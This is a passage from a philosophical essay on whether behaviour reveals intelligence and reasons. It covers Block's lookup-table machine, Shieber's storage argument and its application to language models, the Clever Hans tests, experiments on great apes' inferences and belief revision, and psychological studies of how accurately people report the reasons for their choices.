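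Shieber also defends the amendment. The machine strikes people as unintelligent because it has memorised everything, and he thinks a condition that rules out memorisation is not arbitrary. Since the table grows exponentially and the machine does little real searching, he restates the condition as a requirement that the system not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

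### Why a long conversation is evidence against memorisation

Block thought that a test of behaviour could not check how a system works inside. Shieber accepts that the lookup machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a judge can rule out memorisation, with a negligible chance of error, just by talking to the machine.

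He takes the idea from computer science, where an interactive proof is a series of unpredictable challenges that a bluffer would almost certainly fail. Suppose someone claims to know that two complicated networks have different structures. You secretly choose one, rearrange it on the page and ask which one you chose. If the structures are the same, the person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

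Shieber's argument about conversation has three steps.

1. *From a sample to a capacity.* Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. If the judge picks *k* of them at random, the machine's chance of responding sensibly in more than three quarters is below *e* to the power −*k*/16. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can almost certainly handle a great many conversations that nobody has tried.
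2. *From a capacity to storage.* A machine that relies on memory needs an entry for every conversation it can handle. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ likely texts of *n* characters, and a table that covers them needs at least about 2ⁿ bits. Covering only half of them would let the machine manage texts about one character longer.
3. *From storage to length.* Shieber takes the smallest region that could hold one bit to be about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect a machine here and now has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. Together these give 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and he raises the figure to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A table of that size could cover texts of about 670 characters, or 140 words.

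At 200 words a minute, 140 words take 42 seconds. If a machine keeps replying sensibly for longer than that in enough randomly chosen conversations, it cannot be taking its replies from a stored list unless it is larger than the universe.

The result depends surprisingly little on the physics, because multiplying the storage by ten adds only three or four characters.

| Assumed storage capacity of the universe | Longest text a table could cover | Time at 200 words a minute |
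|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ bits (Seth Lloyd's estimate, leaving out storage that uses gravity) | About 300 characters | 18 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰ bits (from a physical principle that limits information by surface area) | About 400 characters | 24 seconds |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits (Shieber's cautious figure) | About 670 characters | 40 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits (in case that figure is 1,000 orders of magnitude too low) | About 4,000 characters | 4 minutes |

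Block had suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he shortened the estimate by including communication time. His blog post summarising the result, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test that a memorising machine could pass at a few seconds.

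The argument's weak point is its assumption that judges choose conversations at random. Real judges tend to ask common questions, such as how you are and where you come from. A program with good answers to these, and a few tricks for changing the subject, might do well with such judges while covering a tiny fraction of what they could have asked. Shieber's calculation therefore supports the verdict of a judge who asks strange and varied questions much better than that of one who makes small talk. He also notes that a transcript is weaker evidence for people other than the judge, who cannot tell whether the judge kept to topics that the machine was known to handle well.

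### Is the fault in what the machine says?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine is not intelligent. But he thinks the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a man who courts a woman with romantic poetry that someone else is whispering to him. We can learn that the poetry is not the suitor's own by noticing the whisperer, without studying the suitor's brain.

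This is an attractive account of the machine that the programmers made, since they wrote its lines. But nobody wrote the lines of Block's accidental machine, which would say the same things and seems no more intelligent.

A supporter of Ben-Yami could answer that the accidental machine is not using language, because nobody has ever meant anything by its words. Brandom's followers might agree, since on his view a sound counts as an assertion only within a practice of holding speakers to what they say. But then "linguistic behaviour" includes the history of the words and the speaker's standing in that practice, which a judge cannot observe from the conversation alone. This kind of behaviourist might be right about what intelligence is, but the judge would still have only evidence of it.

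### Could the table be a mind in another form?

McDermott asks where the table could have come from. If scriptwriters composed every reply, he thinks the judge is really talking to them. He starts with an actor who answers the judge live, which nobody would count as a machine passing the test. Next he imagines a crowd of actors who record an answer to every possible remark just before the judge makes one. Then they work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole table in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, and he concludes that a table made this way should not be allowed to take the test. This does little to weaken Block's argument, because Block also says that the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

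McDermott's more serious doubt concerns a table produced automatically. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha accurately and is as intelligent as she is. Compilers, which prepare programs to run, often make them faster by working out some results in advance. A compiler with unlimited time and storage could work out and store the Bertha program's reply to each possible first remark, then do the same for each possible second remark, and so on until only a table remained. The program's behaviour would stay the same throughout, and McDermott can find no step at which it would stop being intelligent.

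It does not follow that the table is intelligent. Many small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. To find out what the Bertha program would say, the compiler also has to carry out the program's calculations. If those calculations amount to thinking, the thinking took place while the compiler was running, and the table is a record of it. McDermott calls the compiler's steps mindless, but his argument about the actors implies that storing the results of thought in advance does not make the store able to think.

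His argument does weaken the impression that the table is trivial. Whatever its origin, the table contains an enormous amount of information about how a person would talk. But when the judge asks a question, no process works out an answer from that information.

### Not a table, but does it have reasons?

None of these replies shows that sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence. Block's machine is possible in the sense he needs, and those who add a storage condition accept his main point. But every creature and computer we will ever meet is much smaller than the universe, so a long conversation that keeps taking unexpected turns is very strong evidence that the replies do not come from a table.

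Shieber's calculation applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits if each parameter uses 16 bits. A lookup table of that size could cover every likely text only up to a length of about 44 characters, or nine words. A model that can talk sensibly for five minutes about whatever a judge brings up must therefore be doing something other than looking up its replies in a table.

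That "something else" might still not be reasoning. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is then talking to an intelligent being, the other judge, although the program stores almost nothing. Judges can prevent this by isolating the machine, but Shieber does not claim to have ruled out every other unintelligent method. He says that he has answered Block's argument against the test and that a different argument might succeed.

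Even a system that did work out its replies might not be acting for the reasons it seemed to have. Suppose a judge says that it looks like rain and asks whether to take an umbrella. The machine says yes, but it would have said no if she had said that the sky was clear. Its answer therefore depends on what she said about the weather. The same would be true of Block's table, which has a separate branch for each remark, even though nothing in the table treats rain as a reason to take an umbrella.

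The judge can learn more from this kind of dependence once she has ruled out a table. A system with limited storage cannot keep a separate answer for every question that rain might affect. If it also gives good advice about hanging out washing, watering a garden and moving a picnic indoors, it probably uses the same information about rain each time, which is closer to treating rain as a reason. But the machine might be recommending the umbrella to keep her dry or to give her the yes she seemed to want. If the two aims always led to the same advice, she could talk to it for hours without finding out which it had.

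## Experiments on animals that cannot state their reasons

The judge can find out whether a machine wants to keep her dry or to please her only in a case where the two aims lead to different advice. Animal researchers create such cases deliberately. They set up a situation in which two explanations of an animal's behaviour predict different things, and see what the animal does.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, visitors to a courtyard in Berlin could watch a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He seemed to read German, tell the time and know the calendar, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. A deliberate trick seemed unlikely because his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, charged nothing, and Hans answered other people when von Osten was away.

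Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the tests that explained the horse's success. Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, he showed Hans numerals on cards that nobody else present could see. In another, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst then varied whether Hans, wearing large blinders, could see the questioner.

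| Test | Correct answers with help available | Correct answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42, when the questioner knew the number | 8% of 49, when he did not |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31, when the questioner knew the sum | 3 of 31, when he did not |
| Tapping a number while wearing blinders | 89% of 56, when Hans could see the questioner | 6% of 35, when he could not |

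Hans's admirers said that the horse could tell when questioners did not know the answer, and lost respect for them. That would explain the results with numerals and sums just as well as Pfungst's hypothesis does. But it would not explain the results with blinders, because the questioner always knew the number in those tests. Discomfort would not explain them either, since Hans wore the blinders throughout.

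Pfungst left out of these figures 11 tests in which Hans might have seen the questioner past his blinders. He had learned to be careful about this from earlier tests with smaller blinders. In 39 of those 108 tests, it was doubtful whether Hans could see the questioner, and he answered 72 per cent of the 39 correctly. Anyone who assumed that Hans could not see the questioner in those 39 tests would have concluded that he could answer without seeing the questioner.

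Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners, including Pfungst, did the same without knowing it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

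Whenever the questioner's head moved slightly late, Hans began to lower his hoof for one tap too many and then drew it back. This made him seem to notice and correct his own mistakes, and Ryle would count noticing one's own lapse as a mark of intelligence.

The tests showed that numbers had no influence on what Hans did. He had learned to detect movements that people did not know they were making, so the tests did not show that he was stupid. He may even have stopped tapping at seven in order to get the bread or carrot that followed a correct answer, but the fact that 3 and 4 make 7 was not his reason for stopping.

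### Chrysippus's dog and the silent cup

Sextus Empiricus reports a much older example from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A dog chasing an animal comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus said that the dog in effect reasons that the animal went one of three ways, did not go the first or the second, and therefore went the third. Psychologists call this inference by exclusion.

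The dog might have done something simpler. It could have caught a scent from the third road while sniffing at the second, or it might just keep running when it has one road left to try. An experimenter would have to control what the animal can sense to tell these explanations apart.

Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, put food in one of two cups and tested 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. Sometimes he let an ape look into the cups, or shook them so that the food rattled. In some trials, he gave information only about the empty cup, by showing that it was empty or by shaking it, which made no sound. An ape that knows food would have rattled can work out that the food is in the other cup without having seen or heard it there. As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food in these trials too.

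Call's control tests counted against three simpler explanations. The apes might have chosen any cup that rattled because noise attracted them. They might have avoided the empty cup because they disliked cups that moved silently. Or they might have learned during the study that a rattle usually came before a reward. Call concluded that the apes understood that the food caused the noise.

The results for individual apes don't fully support this conclusion. *Supplemental Material for Inferential Reasoning by Exclusion in Great Apes*, by Hill, Collier-Baker and Suddendorf, reports that only one bonobo and two gorillas in Call's study seemed to infer by exclusion from both sight and sound. His chimpanzees managed it only from sight. Hill and colleagues built on his method and found two chimpanzees that seemed to do both. Chimpanzees have also failed a related test, in which a sound indicated which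 cup held food. They chose at chance whether the sound came before the food dropped or after it, when the food could have caused the sound.

A dog may also have been the wrong animal for Chrysippus's example. Brauer, Kaminski and colleagues found in *Making inferences about the location of hidden food* that dogs were better at using human signals such as pointing, while chimpanzees and bonobos were better at using physical clues such as a rattle. These tests did not involve following a scent, so a dog might still do better at a crossroads than with cups.

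An ape that finds the food may not have reasoned as Chrysippus described. It might just avoid the cup it knows is empty, which leaves only one choice when there are two cups. Call (2022), in *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses*, rejects this explanation for two tasks with three cups.

A different task with three cups gave a less favourable result. The experimenter hides one piece of food in a single cup and another in one of a pair, without showing which. The single cup is certain to hold food, while each cup in the pair has an even chance. Engelmann and colleagues found that 16 chimpanzees did better than chance with two cups but not on this task. An animal would fail in this way if it settled on one place where food might be and did not consider that it might be elsewhere.

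*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that diagnosis. After a chimpanzee chose a cup, the researchers offered it a smaller but certain reward instead. Chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went, so they seemed to treat a guess differently from something they knew.

It is also unclear whether an ape's inference involves anything like "or" and "not". *Descartes' two errors*, a chapter by Call, describes a "protological" kind of reasoning that relies on pairs of contraries, which might include "present" and "absent". The philosopher Michael Rescorla has suggested that Chrysippus's dog might keep a mental map of where its quarry could be and update the probabilities on it. On either account, the animal goes to one place because of what it has found out about another, so whether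 it has a reason does not depend on which account is right.

### When clues conflict

An animal that responds well to one clue might respond badly to a second clue that points elsewhere. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that examined this by giving chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda conflicting evidence about the location of food. Each experiment included between 15 and 23 animals, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

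In the simplest experiments, a chimpanzee received evidence that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received evidence for the other box and could change its mind. The evidence could be strong, such as seeing the food through a clear side of the box, or weak, such as hearing something rattle. The later experiments, which ScienceAlert and 404 Media describe, changed this procedure to rule out simpler explanations.

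| Experiment | What the chimpanzees found out | What they tended to do | Simpler explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Evidence for one box, then stronger or weaker evidence for another | Switch if the new evidence was stronger, and stay if it was weaker | They always follow the latest clue, or always keep to their first choice |
| 3 | Strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for another and none for a third, after which the experimenter removed the first | Choose the box with weak evidence | They notice only the best clue |
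| 4 | Either the same weak clue again or a new one | Switch more often for the new clue | They simply count clues |
| 5 | Something that undermined the evidence for their choice, or something similar that did not | Switch more often when it undermined the evidence | They react to any new object or event |

Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that researchers concluded the animals ranked seeing food above hearing it, and hearing it above seeing traces of it. A rattle could therefore be a better clue than traces but a worse one than the sight of food. This counts against the explanation that the chimpanzees had a fixed habit of approaching or ignoring rattles.

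The fourth experiment is the least convincing. The repeated clue was a second shake of the same box, and the new clue was another piece of food dropping in. A second piece is better evidence that the box contains food, but it also suggests that the box contains more food. Unless the chimpanzees knew that they would get only one piece, they had another motive for choosing that box.

A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives figures for what appear to be three of the five experiments. In the two simplest, 15 chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the first evidence was weak (p < .001). But they did not always choose rationally. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025) says that rational choices were two or three times as common as others, which means that between a quarter and a third of choices were not rational. Scientific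 American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* instead says that the chimpanzees "almost always" chose as the rational model predicted.

### Evidence about evidence

Two kinds of discovery can count against a belief. Suppose the woman with the umbrella expects rain because of a forecast. If she then hears a more reliable forecast of sunshine, she has evidence that it will stay dry. If she notices instead that the forecast she read was last week's, she has no new evidence about today's weather, but she has lost her reason for expecting rain. *Nonverbal Rationality?* calls the first discovery an overriding defeater and the second an undermining defeater. In Bennett's imaginary hive, a bee that objects to another's reason without disputing the conclusion points out an undermining defeater.

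Responding to an undermining defeater is a stricter test than choosing the right box. An animal could choose correctly just by going wherever its expectation of food was strongest, without keeping any trace of what had raised that expectation. Such an animal could not know which expectation to lower when one of its clues turned out to be worthless.

An undermining defeater can also help show which reason an agent is acting on. Noticing the old date should make the woman leave the umbrella behind if she was taking it because of the forecast, but not if she was taking it because of the loan.

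In the fifth experiment, a chimpanzee chose a box after either seeing what looked like food through blurry glass or hearing a rattle. The experimenter then did one of four things.

- After the blurry view, the experimenter revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. The picture explained what the chimpanzee had seen, so there might be no real apple.
- In the comparison condition, the screen was completely clear, and the chimpanzee had as much reason as before to expect food.
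- After the rattle, the experimenter revealed a stone, which could have made the noise.
- In the comparison condition, the experimenter revealed a leaf, which could not.

The leaf served as a control because it should have had the same effect as the stone if chimpanzees switched whenever something inedible turned up. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that 22 chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (p < .001). The effect was about as strong for sounds as for sights. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that nobody had really expected the animals to manage it.

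Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "metacognitively", meaning that they think about their own thinking. This goes further than the result requires. Suppose food is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and always rattles when someone shakes its box. One box in five also contains a stone that rattles, wherever the food is. If A rattles, the chance that the food is in A rises from 1/2 to 5/6, because A is five times as likely to rattle if it contains the food. If a stone then comes out of A, the chance falls back to 1/2, since A would have rattled anyway. Even a weak clue in favour of B would now make B the better choice.

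An animal would pass the test if its expectations followed this calculation, which involves boxes, food, stones and noises but not beliefs or evidence. So the fifth experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees connect a clue with what might have caused it, but weaker evidence that they think about why they believe something.

Other research gives some support to the more ambitious claim. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* found that when new evidence conflicted with equally strong old evidence, apes looked again before choosing, checking first where they had originally expected the food. The paper's explanation is that they were comparing their reason for the earlier belief with the new evidence and recognised that either could be wrong. This is plausible, but an animal might also look again because it is uncertain, without thinking about its uncertainty.

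*Nonverbal Rationality?* tested whether two-year-old children, dogs and pigs would distrust a source that had misled them. An animal that has understood the problem should already be reluctant to follow that source's next clue. All three groups responded to unreliability, but not selectively. Children learn to do this when they are older, so failing the test at one age does not show that a creature will never be able to pass it.

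Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the Ngamba Island work. Engelmann and his colleagues told 404 Media that they were repeating it with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and young children. Most outside comment has been favourable. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition, told Scientific American that the results suggest "a rather complex awareness", but he was agnostic about the form of the animals' thoughts.

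### A rule for every result

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has raised a more general objection to experiments of this kind, in writing about whether chimpanzees know what others can see. Brian Hare and his colleagues had found that a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to take food that a dominant rival could not see, and they thought that it knew what its rival had seen. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the animal might be following a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding any food that a dominant animal has faced.

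The objection does not depend on the details of that experiment. A chimpanzee cannot observe what another animal sees, so it has to infer this from something observable, such as which way the other is facing. But if it can predict what its rival will do from that cue, it does not need to think about what the rival sees. Whatever an experimenter finds, someone can therefore propose a rule that links the cue directly to the behaviour.

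A critic could apply the same reasoning to the boxes and say that a chimpanzee follows the rules "prefer a box in which you saw food to one that rattled" and "leave a rattling box if a stone comes out of it". The critic could then predict the results without referring to evidence or reasons.

The usual reply is that the number of rules soon becomes unreasonable. An animal with a separate rule for each pair of clues needs ten rules for five kinds of clue and 45 for ten kinds. An animal that rates each clue on a single scale needs only ten ratings for ten kinds, and when it meets another kind, it needs one more rating instead of ten more rules. Bennett's search for what unites an animal's behaviour leads to the same conclusion.

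The two accounts differ in their predictions, not just in how tidy they are. If a chimpanzee prefers sight to sound and sound to crumbs, a single scale implies that it will prefer sight to crumbs the first time it must choose between them. A list of separate rules implies nothing about that choice until someone adds a rule for it. Experimenters could also swap the defeaters. A stone should not make a chimpanzee doubt food that it has plainly seen, and a picture of an apple should not make it doubt a rattle. A chimpanzee that tended to abandon any box associated with a stone or a picture would choose wrongly in these cases.

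Povinelli could accept that the animal has a single scale but deny that the scale measures reasons. It might register only how strongly the animal expects food. This limited objection seems right. Counting rules can show that something inside the animal combines many clues, but not that the animal thinks of them as evidence.

He and others have also proposed experiments that would avoid the objection by making the correct prediction depend on the animal's own past experience. Fumihiro Kano and his colleagues ran one with great apes in 2019. Some apes learned that an unfamiliar barrier was opaque, and others learned that they could see through it. All the apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups watched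 the same events, so a rule about what happened in the film could not explain the difference. A critic would have to suppose that the apes had learned a new rule from their own time behind the barrier.

### Reasons that do not travel

If a chimpanzee does respond to evidence, it may do so only when looking for food. Philosophers disagree about whether reasons confined in this way would count as reasons. Susan Hurley argued in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003) that an animal can act for reasons of its own even if they are bound to a particular context. It might infer from a series of encounters how its companions rank, but be unable to make the same kind of inference about food. She called such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

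One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the other one. To get more sweets, she should have pointed to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba pointed to the smaller number. She could act on her reason for choosing the smaller amount, but not when the sweets were in front of her.

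On Hurley's account, an agent must be able to use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends, and it must be possible for it to make mistakes. A useful response alone is therefore not enough. Hans, for example, would stop tapping at a jerk of the head, whatever number he was supposed to tap. An animal can meet Hurley's conditions in one part of its life without being able to apply what it knows elsewhere, and without having any concept of a reason.

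Other philosophers hold that a consideration is an agent's own reason only if the agent can reflect on it. Christine Korsgaard argues that people can ask whether what inclines them to believe or do something is a good reason for it, whereas other animals cannot. On this view, Sheba's success with numerals does not show that she pointed to the smaller one for a reason. She would also have to be able to ask whether getting more sweets was a good reason to point to it.

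Hurley's position seems the better account of acting for a reason. People often act for reasons without examining them, and their reasoning also depends on context. Many who fail the card task with vowels and odd numbers solve a logically identical version in which anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. If failing to transfer a skill showed that someone had no reasons, these people would have none even when they solve the drinking version. Korsgaard's standard may still be right for something more demanding, such as being responsible for what one believes.

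Schleihauf claims that the chimpanzees nearly met that higher standard. She told ScienceAlert that "reflective responsiveness to reason" means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that changing one's mind when the reason is defeated is evidence of this ability. But if animals could track the causes of a rattle without thinking about their beliefs, the experiment has not yet shown that they have the ability. It is still a good example for Hurley of an animal without speech responding to a change in the reasons for what it was doing. If Davidson were right that such animals have no beliefs, we would need another word for what the chimpanzees revised.

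Schleihauf also thinks that people differ from chimpanzees because, as she told Scientific American, "We give and ask for reasons." *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes an experiment on the closest thing to this that chimpanzees might do. A chimpanzee made a choice, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor make the opposite choice. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had received evidence, even when it could not see what the evidence was. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, though the statistical support was much weaker than in the other experiments (p = .043). They seemed to consider whether another animal had grounds for its choice, but they did not have to ask for those grounds or give their own.

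## Experiments comparing stated reasons with the causes of behaviour

Researchers can ask people and language models, but not chimpanzees, to explain their behaviour. Whether these explanations can settle what behaviour alone leaves open depends on how often they are right. Researchers test this by changing something that affects what an agent does, which gives them at least one known cause to compare with the agent's explanation.

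### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared people's stated reasons with the causes of their behaviour, and argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no.

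Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer questions about why they chose something by consulting shared ideas about what usually causes what. People mention the feel of a stocking rather than its place on a table because only the feel is a plausible reason for preferring it. If this is right, people should also report plausible factors that had no effect.

In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved they were, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Those who had read it as part of the extract therefore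 seemed to know no more about its effect on them than students who were guessing.

On this account, people often explain their own behaviour correctly, but not by introspection. A woman who says she took her umbrella because of the clouds is probably right, but her neighbour would have given the same reason.

The experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The factor the experimenters changed may also have been only one of several causes, so people could have been right that something else mattered more.

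Another of their experiments shows how much this second point matters. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping the pair would lead more of them to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and instead gave reasons such as "my mother uses Tide". But if 10 per cent would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after a cue did not need the cue. We cannot tell which students these were, but for them the reason they gave may be a complete explanation.

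It is also unclear what the shoppers' answers were about. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people might have a habit of shopping around, and so hold off choosing the things they see first. Suppose a shopper with this habit works from left to right, finds that the last pair feels softest, and picks it for that reason. Softness is then the reason she acted on, and position explains only why that pair seemed soft. It can be true both that she chose the pair because it felt softest and that she chose it because of its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself.

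This defence works only if the impression of softness came before the choice. If the shopper chose first and noticed the softness when someone asked her why, she invented her reason. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

### Explanations from a divided brain

Experiments on split-brain patients come closer to identifying the cause of a single action. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what appears on the right of the visual field. The right half controls the left hand and receives what appears on the left. An experimenter can therefore show something to the right half alone, then ask the patient for an explanation, which the left half produces.

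*Creative brains* describes the classic case, in which experimenters showed a patient's right hemisphere a snowy scene and his left hemisphere a chicken claw, then asked him to choose a related picture with each hand. His left hand pointed to a shovel and his right hand to a chicken. When they asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken coop, rather than saying that he had no idea. *A little history goes a long way* recounts another demonstration, in which a patient's right hemisphere received the written command "stand up". He stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

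These cases avoid the problem with the detergent. The experimenter knows that this patient stood up on this occasion because of the command, not to stretch. The patient's explanation was sensible and apparently sincere, so someone who had not seen the command would have had no reason to doubt it.

The speaking half of the brain may have had some information about the command or the snow, although the usual account assumes it had none. *Visual integration across fixation* reports growing evidence that the division is not absolute, since split-brain patients can report, in speech or with either hand, that something has appeared anywhere in view and where it was. One patient seemed to combine information from both sides when the task forced a deliberate response. Even if some information about the snow did cross over, cleaning a chicken coop was still not the reason the left hand chose the shovel.

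A more serious limit is that surgery had cut these patients off from the causes of the behaviour they were trying to explain. Their answers show that a person can produce a false explanation without noticing anything wrong, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

### Defending a choice that nobody made

In their 2005 paper "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues reported a way to produce similar explanations in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, but on three of the fifteen trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. On some trials, the experimenter asked participants for the reasons behind their choice.

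Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of these swaps when they happened, and no more than about a quarter even counting suspicions they voiced later. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers found little difference between these explanations and those of real choices in how detailed, emotional or certain they were. They called the effect choice blindness.

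A participant who says she chose a woman for her earrings, when the woman she chose wore none, must be wrong about her original choice. But "she looks friendly" might be true of both faces. A participant might also have looked at the photograph in her hand and truthfully said what she liked about it. Because the experimenters never established why anyone preferred a face, the study does not show how often people explain their real choices correctly. It shows most clearly that a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence that the explanation fits the choice, since people can give one just as easily for a choice they did not make.

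### When people's reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson's work challenged psychologists who rely on what people tell them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on how a person comes to make it. People can reliably report what they were attending to at the time, particularly if they say it aloud as they go. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and they are often wrong. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports that others had found.

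They also proposed a way to tell good reports from weak ones. If a psychologist asks someone who has just solved a puzzle whether she broke it into smaller goals, a yes proves little, because she could say it without remembering anything. But if she at once names particular goals that suit the puzzle and fit the order of her moves, it is hard to see how she could have done so without remembering them. By the same standard, the woman with the umbrella gives a better report if she recalls a particular thought ("I saw the umbrella and remembered that I was meeting its owner") than if she makes a general claim about herself that she could make on any day ("I always return things").

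Ericsson and Simon's reply fits the stocking experiment well, since the shoppers probably never thought about position. It fits some of Nisbett and Wilson's other evidence less well. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their subjects knew that other people were there but insisted that this had not affected them. People can notice something without noticing its effect on them. Ericsson and Simon's account therefore supports people's reports of what they were thinking better than it supports their claims about which thought or feature of the situation influenced their behaviour.

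Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested claims of the second kind. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, participants said how much each feature had mattered to them.

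To check these reports, the researchers estimated the weights that best explained the choices. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.62 to her, and one that scores 0.4 and 1.0 is worth 0.50, so she chooses the first. A single choice fits many different sets of weights, but 100 choices narrow them down considerably.

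However, people sometimes take shortcuts. They may decide on one feature alone, treat all the features they care about as equally important, or notice which home is better on a feature but not by how much. Only about 40 per cent of participants seemed to use none of these shortcuts. Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighed all the features in full, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own methods.

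| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 (0.86 in a repeat with new pairs of homes) | 0.57 |
| The same for observers who saw all the choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| People who identified their own method completely | 35% (36% in the repeat) | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights followed exactly the same pattern as the actual ones. The 147 decision scientists to whom Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes predicted an average of only 0.44. The actual average was high partly because some participants used a single feature and only had to name it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants knew less about their methods than about their weights. More than half misreported at least one of the shortcuts, though guessing would have given a completely correct answer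 only one time in six.

According to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people explain their choices only by applying common knowledge or by noticing what they tend to choose. If so, the observers, who saw all the same choices, should have done equally well. They did worse, although the researchers paid them for accuracy and did not pay the people who made the choices. This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that others cannot work out from watching. It does not quite prove introspection, because a person might remember having hated a small flat and infer from this that size matters to her.

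The task was also easier than it would be in most of life, because the features were laid out in a table and participants had instructions from the start to notice how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues think people may know less about influences that are less explicit, and may have motives for not knowing or not admitting what sways them when they deal with other people. Davidson's poisoner, who liked only one of his two motives, may be such a case.

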